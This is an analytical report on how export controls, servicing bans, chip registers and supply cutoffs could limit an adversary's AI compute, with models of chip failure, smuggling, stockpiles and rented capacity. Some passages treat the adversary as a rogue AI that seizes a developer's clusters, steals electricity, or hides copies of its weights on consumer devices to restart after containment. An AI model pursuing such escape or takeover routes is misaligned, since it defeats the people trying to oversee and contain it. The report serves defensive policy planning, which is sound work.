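A fab could lose output if its machines break down, or yield if they drift out of calibration. DUV production of advanced chips is especially sensitive to drift because the fab exposes a layer several times and each pattern has to line up with the one before.

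Small errors compound over many exposures. If a chip needs 30 critical exposures and drift ruins an extra 1% of chips at each, only 74% (0.99^30) of the chips that would have worked still do. Hindustan Times quotes industry insiders who put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%. This drift would cut it to about 30%. An older design with five critical exposures would lose only 5% of its working chips. The 30 exposures and the 1% are assumptions, since neither ASML nor SMIC publishes the real numbers.

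Breakdowns are just as uncertain. Each machine might break down once every two years on average and need a part that only ASML can supply. If these failures are random and the fab has no spares, 61% of the machines will still work after 12 months and 47% after 18. But the fab could strip broken machines for parts. If each stripped machine supplied enough for four repairs, 86% would still work after 18 months.

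The fabs could also reserve their best machines for AI processors, so a servicing ban would first hurt production of chips for cars and appliances. The ban might therefore look effective in the industry's overall figures long before it reduced the supply of AI chips.

They might find other engineers as well. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times, expects that under a servicing ban the machines would go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the lithography business. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. If this one expert is right, the ban would help China build its own machines.

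The figure of 12 to 18 months is possible, but a defender shouldn't plan around it. Better evidence would have to come from ASML's failure records, the fabs' inventories of parts, or the experience of a fab that had lost its supplier's engineers. (Whether ASML could disable its machines remotely is a separate matter.)

### Export licenses and the foreign direct product rule

The main legal tool is the export license. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which products, buyers and uses require one. It can judge applications case by case, start from a presumption of denial, or refuse them as a matter of policy. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American goods. Tom's Hardware reports that the bureau added Huawei in 2019, SMIC in 2020 and YMTC in 2022.

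Cutting off a supply is simple when the product is exported from the United States. But ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, and TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan. American law can apply to foreign products like these in two ways.

Under one rule, a product shipped from one foreign country to another still needs an American license if controlled American parts or software make up a large enough share of its value. The share below which no license is needed is called the de minimis threshold.

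The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made. It can cover a foreign item produced directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment comes from such technology. TSMC uses American tools and design software, so Washington can forbid it to make chips for a chosen customer even if those chips never enter the United States.

The government used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and later extended it to chipmaking equipment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary against the bill by Amuse on X. A major set of additions to the rule was released on December 2, 2024 (Federal Register, 2025). In explaining them, the Commerce Department called controls on chipmaking equipment and parts central to countering China's plans for advanced chip production (Federal Register, 2024).

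A foreign company obeys because it could face American penalties and lose the parts, software and customers it needs. That threat is strong as long as the company can't replace them elsewhere. Each use of the rule also gives foreign companies a reason to design products without American parts.

Diplomacy has sometimes worked where the law did not apply. According to Amuse on X, a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine during Donald Trump's first term, and its American content was below the threshold, so the United States had no simple way to block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export license lapse, and the machine never shipped.

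### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would turn this kind of pressure into a legal deadline. Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten co-sponsors introduced it in the House on April 2, 2026, and senators from both parties introduced a companion bill. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a statement by an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that the act would close the gap between American controls and weaker allied ones. Without matching rules, a Chinese fab that can't buy an American tool may be able to buy a similar one from Japan or the Netherlands.

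The original text, US Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out the following procedure:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, American officials list the equipment and the Chinese fabs that the controls will cover.
2. They immediately start negotiating with allied countries that make such equipment, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to obtain equivalent controls.
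3. By day 150, they either certify that every ally has complied or name those that have not.
4. For the countries they name, they extend American jurisdiction to the equipment itself, or restrict the use of American components inside it.

The proposed law would cover all immersion DUV machines, however precise they are, and tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections inside stacked memory. It would therefore hinder Chinese production of HBM as well as processors. Even a trace of controlled American content would bring a foreign product under the rules. According to Tom's Hardware, this would cover virtually every advanced chipmaking tool in the world. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be largely exempt, and the law would expire after five years.

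The original bill would also have required a license for servicing at the listed fabs and set a policy of refusing such licenses. It defines servicing to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. A House committee version from April (US House of Representatives, 2026) still requires a license but drops the policy of refusal for servicing. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a June proposal to add the bill to the annual defense bill, does the same and gives allies more time.

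| | Original House bill, April | House amendment, June | Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | License required, policy of denial | License required | License required, policy of denial |

The Senate column follows Zhang's account. Amuse on X adds that officials there would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would cause material harm.

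The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that it would be part of a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill. According to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott later gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final defense package, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The final text was not yet public and both chambers still had to pass the package, but they have passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

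Eastland reports that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so. The Hindustan Times reports an eight-month deadline for the allies. Both details match the House version, so the final text probably resembles it.

If the House timetable became law on December 31, 2026, the allies' deadline would fall on August 28, 2027, or October 27 with the extension. That is 17 to 19 months after the bill's introduction. If officials then refused all servicing licenses and IO+'s estimate were right, yields would start to fall between August 2028 and April 2029. Chinese fabs could spend the months before the deadline buying machines and parts. The House and Senate drafters knew this, since under the original bill officials who grant an extension would have to explain how they have prevented stockpiling.

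The Dutch government objects more to being compelled than to export controls themselves. It has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019 and restricted sales of the best DUV machines in 2023. In June 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against the bill in Washington (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). He accepted the aim of keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but insisted that this "must happen on a voluntary basis". By November his government was calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop the bill.

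Restricting supplies also puts sales at risk, by up to $9 billion according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s November article reports a warning from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that is about €4.7 billion, or roughly €16 million a year for each of the approximately 300 machines IO+ counts in China. This seems too much for maintenance alone, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of new machines.

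ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying the American one, because China has rules against complying with some foreign sanctions. Dassen argues that the restrictions would also speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim has some support. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That growth happened under the existing, looser controls, so it doesn't show how much a stricter ban would add.

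Amuse on X objects for a different reason: the president can already tighten controls, refuse licenses and bargain with allies, and a fixed deadline would limit what he could offer them in return. In an emergency, this existing authority is more useful to a defender than the bill, because the Commerce Department can issue a rule without waiting for Congress. But a later administration can withdraw the rule just as easily, and a machine ban has to last for years to have much effect, so a statute is better suited to a ban.

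### What a selective cutoff and a general halt demand

A selective cutoff requires governments to agree on who the adversary is. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then have to keep their companies from supplying it, even when this loses those companies money. Other buyers have little reason to object, and some would gain from the chips the adversary no longer receives. Enforcement is the hard part, because the adversary can look for a reseller, a front company or a cloud provider in any country that still gets chips.

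A general halt would be simpler to enforce because inspectors would only need to confirm that a few plants had stopped, rather than trace each chip to its user. But every government would have to give up its own supply and the income and military advantages that come with it. American export law couldn't impose such a halt, since it doesn't stop an American factory from supplying an American buyer. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would each need domestic authority to close production lines.

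China would also have to agree to a general halt. If the allies stopped production and SMIC did not, SMIC's share of new AI chips would rise from a small fraction to nearly all. The allies would keep their much larger installed stock, but almost all further growth would go to China. A general halt is therefore more plausible as part of an agreement between the United States and China than as a measure either side takes alone.

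AI chips are a small part of advanced processor production, so if the advanced fabs closed, most of the lost chips would be for phones, computers and other products. Halting packaging would stop most new AI chips and leave the rest of the industry running. But the fabs could still make AI processors and store them, so production might recover quickly once packaging resumed.

### When the adversary is a developer at home

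Most leading developers are American, and export controls were not written for them. As Amuse on X points out, the president's authority under the export law covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers (changes of user or use inside a foreign country). When an American developer buys GPUs for a data center in Texas, no export takes place, and the foreign direct product rule gives the government no clear way to stop the sale.

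To cut off a domestic developer, the government would need another legal basis, such as a new statute, emergency powers or a court order. The developer could challenge the decision in court, whereas a foreign state has no comparable right to American chips. Judges might want evidence of danger that the government could not easily provide or make public. But once a court had upheld the order, it would be easier to enforce than one against a foreign state, because officials could inspect the developer's buildings, demand its records and order its cloud providers to end its access.

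Companies might act before the government did. If their contracts allowed it, cloud providers could refuse new capacity to developers that rent their hardware, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that builds its own data centers depends more on Nvidia or another chip supplier. Neither kind of supplier has much commercial reason to turn away one of its largest customers.

If an AI system had taken over a developer's clusters, the legal position would be simpler in one respect, because the company would be a victim and would probably cooperate. But the takeover would be hard to discover, since orders for new chips would still come from a legitimate customer.

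Proposed international agreements would cover domestic developers by tracking every new chip, whoever bought it. Barnett argues for starting the tracking at the plants while only a few of them make advanced chips. The plant would enter each chip's identity in a register, the seller would report the buyer and the site, and the owner would report any later move or resale. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips they found in data centers. A government that had agreed to limit a developer's compute could refuse to register further deliveries to that developer, even one on its own territory.

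At the current rate of growth, such a register would cover more than half of the world's compute within a year. It would still miss older chips and any plant that a government kept secret.

American lawmakers have proposed part of this system in the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. This suggests that tracking can work when owners cooperate, but software reports are less reliable if an owner tampers with them.

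The act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most AI compute is. An international agreement would have to include them, and Congress would probably need to pass a separate law to make the register legally binding there. Even then, a register of chip owners and locations would not reveal an adversary that was secretly using someone else's chips. Cloud companies would also have to check who their customers were and what those customers were running.

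## Calculating the effect of a cutoff that works perfectly

This calculation assumes that from the day of the cutoff the adversary gets no new chips, whether by smuggling them in or making its own. It also assumes that the adversary has no hidden stockpile and can't rent computing power from cloud companies. No real cutoff would be this tight, so the result is an upper limit on how much a cutoff could restrict the adversary's hardware.

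### A model of the adversary's stock

The adversary's compute next year equals its compute this year, minus the chips that fail, plus the chips it receives:

C₁ = C₀ − fC₀ + N

- C₀ is the adversary's compute on the day of the cutoff, in H100-equivalents. It includes chips that have arrived but aren't running yet.
- f is the fraction of those chips that fail during the year and that the adversary can't repair.
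- N is the new supply during the year.
- C₁ is the adversary's compute one year later.

A perfect cutoff sets N to zero. After t years, the adversary's computing power is C₀(1 − f)^t, which shrinks over time, or stays level if nothing fails.

To compare the adversary with everyone else, let R₀ be the rest of the world's compute on the day of the cutoff and g the factor by which it grows each year. The adversary's share after t years is:

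share = C₀(1 − f)^t / [C₀(1 − f)^t + R₀g^t]

In the running example the adversary starts with 5% of world compute and everyone else has 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Leaving out chip failures for now:

- after one year: 5 / (5 + 95 × 3.3) ≈ 1.6%
- after two years: 5 / (5 + 95 × 3.3²) ≈ 0.5%

The adversary keeps the computing power it already has. If it started with 1 million H100-equivalents, it still has 1 million after two years, while everyone else's total has grown from 19 million to 207 million.

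### How fast everyone else's compute grows

The 3.3 comes from a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the computing power sold each quarter, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The data include the surge of 2023, so the figure is probably too high for a cutoff that starts now. Since 2024, quarterly sales have grown only about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

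These rates describe sales, but the model uses the growth rate of the total stock, which slows later than sales do. Epoch AI finds that the stock still tripled in 2025. Its reasoning suggests the stock will grow two- to threefold in 2026, because big cloud companies are raising their spending by about 70% a year and a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2).

Dean (2025) forecasts slower growth in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expects growth of 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and factories producing 1.65 times as much chip area each year. His forecast for the end of 2025 was 18 million H100-equivalents, slightly below Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million. After 2027, he expects a shortage of wafer capacity to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold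 a year and overall growth to about 1.7-fold.

The table shows the adversary's share for each of these rates, without chip failures.

| Yearly growth of everyone else's compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3.3× (trend since 2022) | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2.7× (bottom of the interval) | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
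| 2.5× (sales trend since 2024) | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.25× (Dean's forecast) | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.7× (Dean's slowdown after 2027) | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Even at a growth rate of 1.7× a year, the adversary loses about two fifths of its share in the first year. The calculations below use 2.5×, which seems the best guess for the next year or two.

This decline depends entirely on others continuing to buy chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice the adversary's whole stock in the example. But spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that nothing guarantees rapid growth after 2026. If the boom ended, the adversary's share would stop falling even with the cutoff still in force.

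### Selective cutoff and general halt compared

Under a general halt, the adversary's share stays at 5% for as long as the halt lasts, provided that chips fail at the same rate on both sides. This is how three policies compare after two years, starting from a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and again leaving out failures:

| | Adversary's compute | Everyone else's compute | Adversary's share |
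|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 6.3 million | 119 million | 5% |
| Selective cutoff | 1 million | 119 million | 0.8% |
| General halt | 1 million | 19 million | 5% |

The adversary's share of computing power is the same whether defenders do nothing or all production stops, so share alone is a poor measure of a cutoff's effect. A cutoff aimed only at the adversary and a general halt both deny it 5.3 million H100-equivalents, but the general halt also denies everyone else 100 million.

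Whether a general halt is worse than a selective cutoff depends on the danger. If the worry is that the adversary will train a model above some size, the two policies limit it equally well, because its absolute compute is what matters. A general halt also stops a second adversary from growing unnoticed. But in a contest between the adversary and its opponents, a selective cutoff leaves the adversary with a sixth of the share of compute it would have under a halt.

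The "no cutoff" row assumes that the adversary's computing power grows only as fast as the world's, but a leading developer's may grow faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. An adversary growing at that rate would go from 1 million H100-equivalents to 16 million in two years, so it would lose far more to a cutoff than the adversary in the table would.

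### How long the chips last

Epoch AI leaves chip failures out of its world totals because sales add compute much faster than failures remove it. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but an adversary with no new supply can't replace chips that fail, so its stock shrinks at the rate they fail.

Public measurements of that rate are scarce. One of the best comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes the training of a large language model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate would be:

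f = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, because technicians can often get a failed GPU working again by restarting it or reseating it in its server. But 54 days is too short to measure how chips wear after five years of hard use. Power supplies, cooling pumps and network cards also fail, although an adversary could buy many of those from ordinary electronics suppliers.

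The next table shows the share of the stock that still works at three failure rates. The 3% and 20% rates are assumptions, meant to cover a carefully maintained stock and a badly worn one.

| Yearly failure rate | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until half has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 83% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

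Without spare GPUs, the adversary would have to reorganize its servers as GPUs failed. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs. If 9% of GPUs fail each year, the chance that all eight still work after one year is 0.91⁸, or 47%. More than half of the servers would have at least one failed GPU, even though 91% of the GPUs still worked. Technicians could fix this by taking working GPUs out of some servers to complete others, which is routine work for a state or a company. An AI with only remote access to its machines would need people or robots to do it.

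Failures also interrupt training. Meta's run stopped about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on a million H100s at once would stop every three minutes. The adversary would need software that keeps training when a chip fails, or would have to train on fewer of its chips.

Chip failures don't change the adversary's share much in the first years. With an annual failure rate of 9%, its share after two years of a selective cutoff is 0.7% instead of 0.8%. Failures matter more under a general halt. If the adversary lost 9% of its chips a year and everyone else, with better stocks of spares, lost only 3%, its share would still be 3.7% after five years. A defender relying on the adversary's chips to break would have to wait most of a decade.

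### Why obsolete chips still count

Companies often replace AI chips long before they break. Epoch AI finds that an older generation of Nvidia chips tends to make up less than half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction. Its share falls because newer chips add more computing power, not because the old ones have stopped working.

A business may retire a chip simply because newer ones are better. Dean estimates that a data center needed 1.3 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent in 2023 and will need 0.55 in 2027, so an owner with limited power or floor space earns more by using it for new chips. The owner then writes off the old chip after a few years, and readers can easily mistake that period for the chip's physical lifetime.

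A hostile user doesn't need to earn a profit and has no new chips to replace its old ones, so it would keep running them as long as they were worth their electricity. A million H100-equivalents at 1.3 kilowatts each would use about 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $900 million, which a state or a large company could pay. An AI that stole its electricity along with its chips would pay nothing. Defenders should therefore estimate how long the adversary's stock will last from physical failure rates, not accounting lifetimes.

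### Whether the decline comes soon enough

With growth of 2.5× a year, the adversary's share halves roughly every nine months, but a capable AI might act much faster. Dean projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. He expects such a company to have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so 6% is about 1 million, the size of the adversary's stock in the running example. In one week each copy would do nearly a year's worth of thinking, while the adversary's share would fall from 5% to 4.9%.

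Dean says this part of his forecast depends heavily on the AI 2027 scenario, and it assumes specialized chips and much better algorithms. Faster thinking also wouldn't speed up everything an AI does, since it would wait as long as anyone else for a laboratory culture to grow or for someone to open an email. But even at a tenth of the speed Dean forecasts, it would do five weeks of thinking in a week, and the cutoff would have had almost no effect in that time.

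How much a cutoff helps in a contest depends on the total computing work each side does during it. Over T years, the work done by an adversary with no failures is proportional to C₀T, and the work done by everyone else is proportional to R₀(g^T − 1) / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column below applies this result to the earlier race for 1,000 software flaws, of which the adversary would find 50 first without a cutoff.

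| Length of the contest | Adversary's share at the end | Adversary's share of all work done | Flaws it finds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.9% | 5.0% | 50 |
| 1 month | 4.6% | 4.8% | 48 |
| 3 months | 4.0% | 4.5% | 45 |
| 1 year | 2.1% | 3.1% | 31 |
| 3 years | 0.3% | 1.0% | 10 |

A perfect cutoff prevents 2 of the 50 losses in a one-month contest and 40 in a three-year contest. In the one-month contest, defenders could prevent as many losses by using about 4% more of their existing chips. The pattern would be the same if the other side devoted only a constant fraction of its compute to defense.

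People who plan for emergencies mostly consider faster measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organization RAND, examines three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world:

- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a wide area;
- a shutdown of the global internet;
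- specialized AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources.

The study examines measures that a government could in principle carry out alone and at short notice. A chip cutoff is not included, but the study covers only a selection of options, so the omission doesn't imply a judgment against it. Still, a cutoff that lowers the adversary's share by less than half a percentage point in a month would hardly be fast enough to qualify.

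Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, orders responses to a hostile AI from least to most drastic. A fairly early step is switching off clusters or whole cloud regions that the AI is already using. Shutting down production is among the last steps, along with shutting down the power supply, and he expects steps this drastic to harm billions of people. He adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. In terms of the model, switching off a data center reduces C₀ at once, while a chip cutoff can only set N to zero.

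Late detection makes C₀ larger. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. If the adversary in the example kept its 5% share for another year before defenders acted, the cutoff would freeze its stock at 2.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million.

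A cutoff is better suited to a rival state that needs years to turn compute into military or economic power, or to a reckless developer whose next model needs several times as many chips as its last. It could also help after an emergency, such as one Gruetzemacher describes in which an AI survives containment by hiding copies of its weights on consumer devices and restarts once the restrictions are lifted. Keeping the internet off for years to prevent this would be ruinous. Withholding large shipments of AI chips from unverified buyers for that long would do much less damage, and it would make it harder for a restarted AI to regain its former size.

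Some slow dangers involve no single adversary for a selective cutoff to target. In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, people lose control over many years because every sector comes to depend on AI systems and human skills fade. A general halt might slow the process, but the AI systems that people already depended on would keep running.

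## Adjusting for stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

A perfect cutoff sets the adversary's new supply to zero. In practice some chips would still get through, so the model needs three more terms:

- S is the reserve, meaning chips or parts that the adversary put aside before the cutoff, in H100-equivalents.
- L is the leak, the H100-equivalents that it gains each year despite the cutoff.
- B is what it can borrow by renting chips that someone else owns.

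If the leak is the same every year, the adversary's own stock after t years is:

C_t = (C₀ + S)(1 − f)^t + L × [1 − (1 − f)^t] / f

The adversary can use C_t + B. The first part of the formula shrinks as chips fail, while the second grows toward L/f, the level at which failures equal each year's deliveries.

| Source of supply | Term | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips in storage | S | As long as any other chips, once installed |
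| Unfinished processor dies | S | Until the dies or the memory for them run out |
| Stored HBM | S | Until the memory or the dies run out |
| Machines bought in advance | L | Years, if the fab can maintain them |
| Smuggled chips | L | As long as someone else can buy chips and resell them |
| Licensed sales | L | Until either government withdraws permission |
| Rented chips | B | Until the provider ends access |

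Dies, memory and machines help only an adversary with its own chip industry, which mainly means China.

### Finished chips, dies and memory in storage

About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to two unnamed people in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so this would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of the computing power Epoch AI estimates Chinese owners had at the end of 2025. Washington had approved sales of the H200, but Beijing was blocking large imports because it didn't want to depend more on American technology.

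Beijing could let the chips in at any time, and an American cutoff would give it a strong reason to. A defender should therefore count them as part of China's reserve.

Huawei also obtained processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, that TSMC had made for intermediaries. Huawei doesn't disclose how many it still has. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has one die, as 0.34 H100-equivalents and the 910C, which has two, as 0.77. Huawei could therefore turn a million stored dies into about 340,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents. The Ascends that ChinaTalk counted have been in production since early 2024 and contain about 1.9 million dies. At that pace, Huawei would use another million in about a year.

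Those dies are useless without memory and packaging. Suppose Huawei had 2 million dies and 4 million stacks of HBM (both numbers are invented), and each finished processor needed two dies and eight stacks. Huawei would have enough dies for a million processors but enough memory for only half a million. The part that runs out first limits production, so a defender would want to know which part that is before deciding which supply to cut.

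### Machines bought in advance

Chinese firms reportedly bought over $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 such machines are thought to be running in their fabs. IO+ took both figures from the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. They match a report by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington research group. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* describes that report in more detail.

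CTS counts 343 immersion DUV machines that Chinese chipmakers imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding foreign-owned fabs in China. About 270 are of one model, the NXT:1980i. Chinese fabs bought about 90 of these in 2024 and 89 in 2025.

These figures count machines delivered, and Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear how many are working. ASML's published accounts can't confirm the yearly numbers, but they make them plausible. ASML sold 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so China would have taken about 70% and 68% of them, respectively. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, also found that most of ASML's immersion machines went to China in 2024. China's share was only 26% in 2022, according to *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026), a Russian article on the CTS report.

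The $13 billion looks slightly high. Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik* gives a top price of €60 million (about $70 million) for a DUV machine, and 179 machines at that price would cost $12.5 billion. The total may include other models or purchases from early 2026.

There is less evidence for IO+'s claim that CXMT and YMTC have stored enough machines for three years of expansion. Hardwareluxx traces it to the *Financial Times*, and Clubic's *RAM* says the newspaper had only one source. YMTC mainly makes flash memory for storage, so probably only CXMT's machines could add to the supply of HBM. The three-year figure also depends on both companies expanding at the pace they now plan.

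Processor fabs have also been buying equipment in advance. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* estimated that Huawei's fab network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

The leakage term L includes chipmaking machines because each one produces additional chips every year. The size of that leak depends on what the fabs can make with older technology.

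### Smuggled chips

The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An estimated 480,000 arrived in 2025, compared with 159,000 in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated sales on the Chinese gray market from the number of sellers and the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000.

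Almost 90% of the 282,000 comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, but they explicitly claim that only $510 million worth reached China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

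The amount of undetected smuggling is even harder to judge. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The estimate of total smuggling could vary eightfold because of that range alone.

Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. But ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

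Customs records are a more independent check on smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large is consistent with substantial smuggling, though customs records can also disagree for other reasons.

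Enforcement has had some results. Prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees, and a plea deal in another case covered 1,776 H100s. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may reduce smuggling. But Allen told a House committee in written testimony that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. With that many networks, closing one or two would probably not stop the trade for long.

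Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service large clusters built from them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. In the model, that would mean a higher failure rate.

### Licensed sales

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The rules that followed limited shipments to 50% of the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The rules also required independent testing in the United States.

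Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped the shipments without explaining why (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). The Hopper generation includes the H100 and the H200. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA* gives a price of about $27,000 for an H200, so $2.4 billion would have bought about 90,000 H200s.

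That is hard to reconcile with 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in earlier quarters, or may not have completed them. Otherwise, the Hong Kong figure is probably too high.

Weaker chips could be a larger source of supply. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and are worth over $35 billion in total at list price. A complete cutoff would have to stop these sales too.

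### Rented chips

Renting may have given China more compute than any other source. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Domestic chips came to 904,000 and legal imports to 460,000. The rental figure is the least certain of the three, because cloud companies don't say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

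ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. That objection seems weak. Chips in a Malaysian data center are as close to each other as chips in any other data center, and only instructions, data and results have to cross the border.

Until late 2026, it seemed legal to rent Chinese companies the computing power of advanced chips in third countries. A 2023 American rule barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly cover renting out their computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Commerce Department now says the rule always covered such rentals.

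In November 2026 the department issued a rule that explicitly covers rentals. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

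Under the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s could run about 1,500 copies of a model on long tasks. The threshold could therefore limit large training runs and mass use, but it would not stop an adversary that needed only a few hundred copies.

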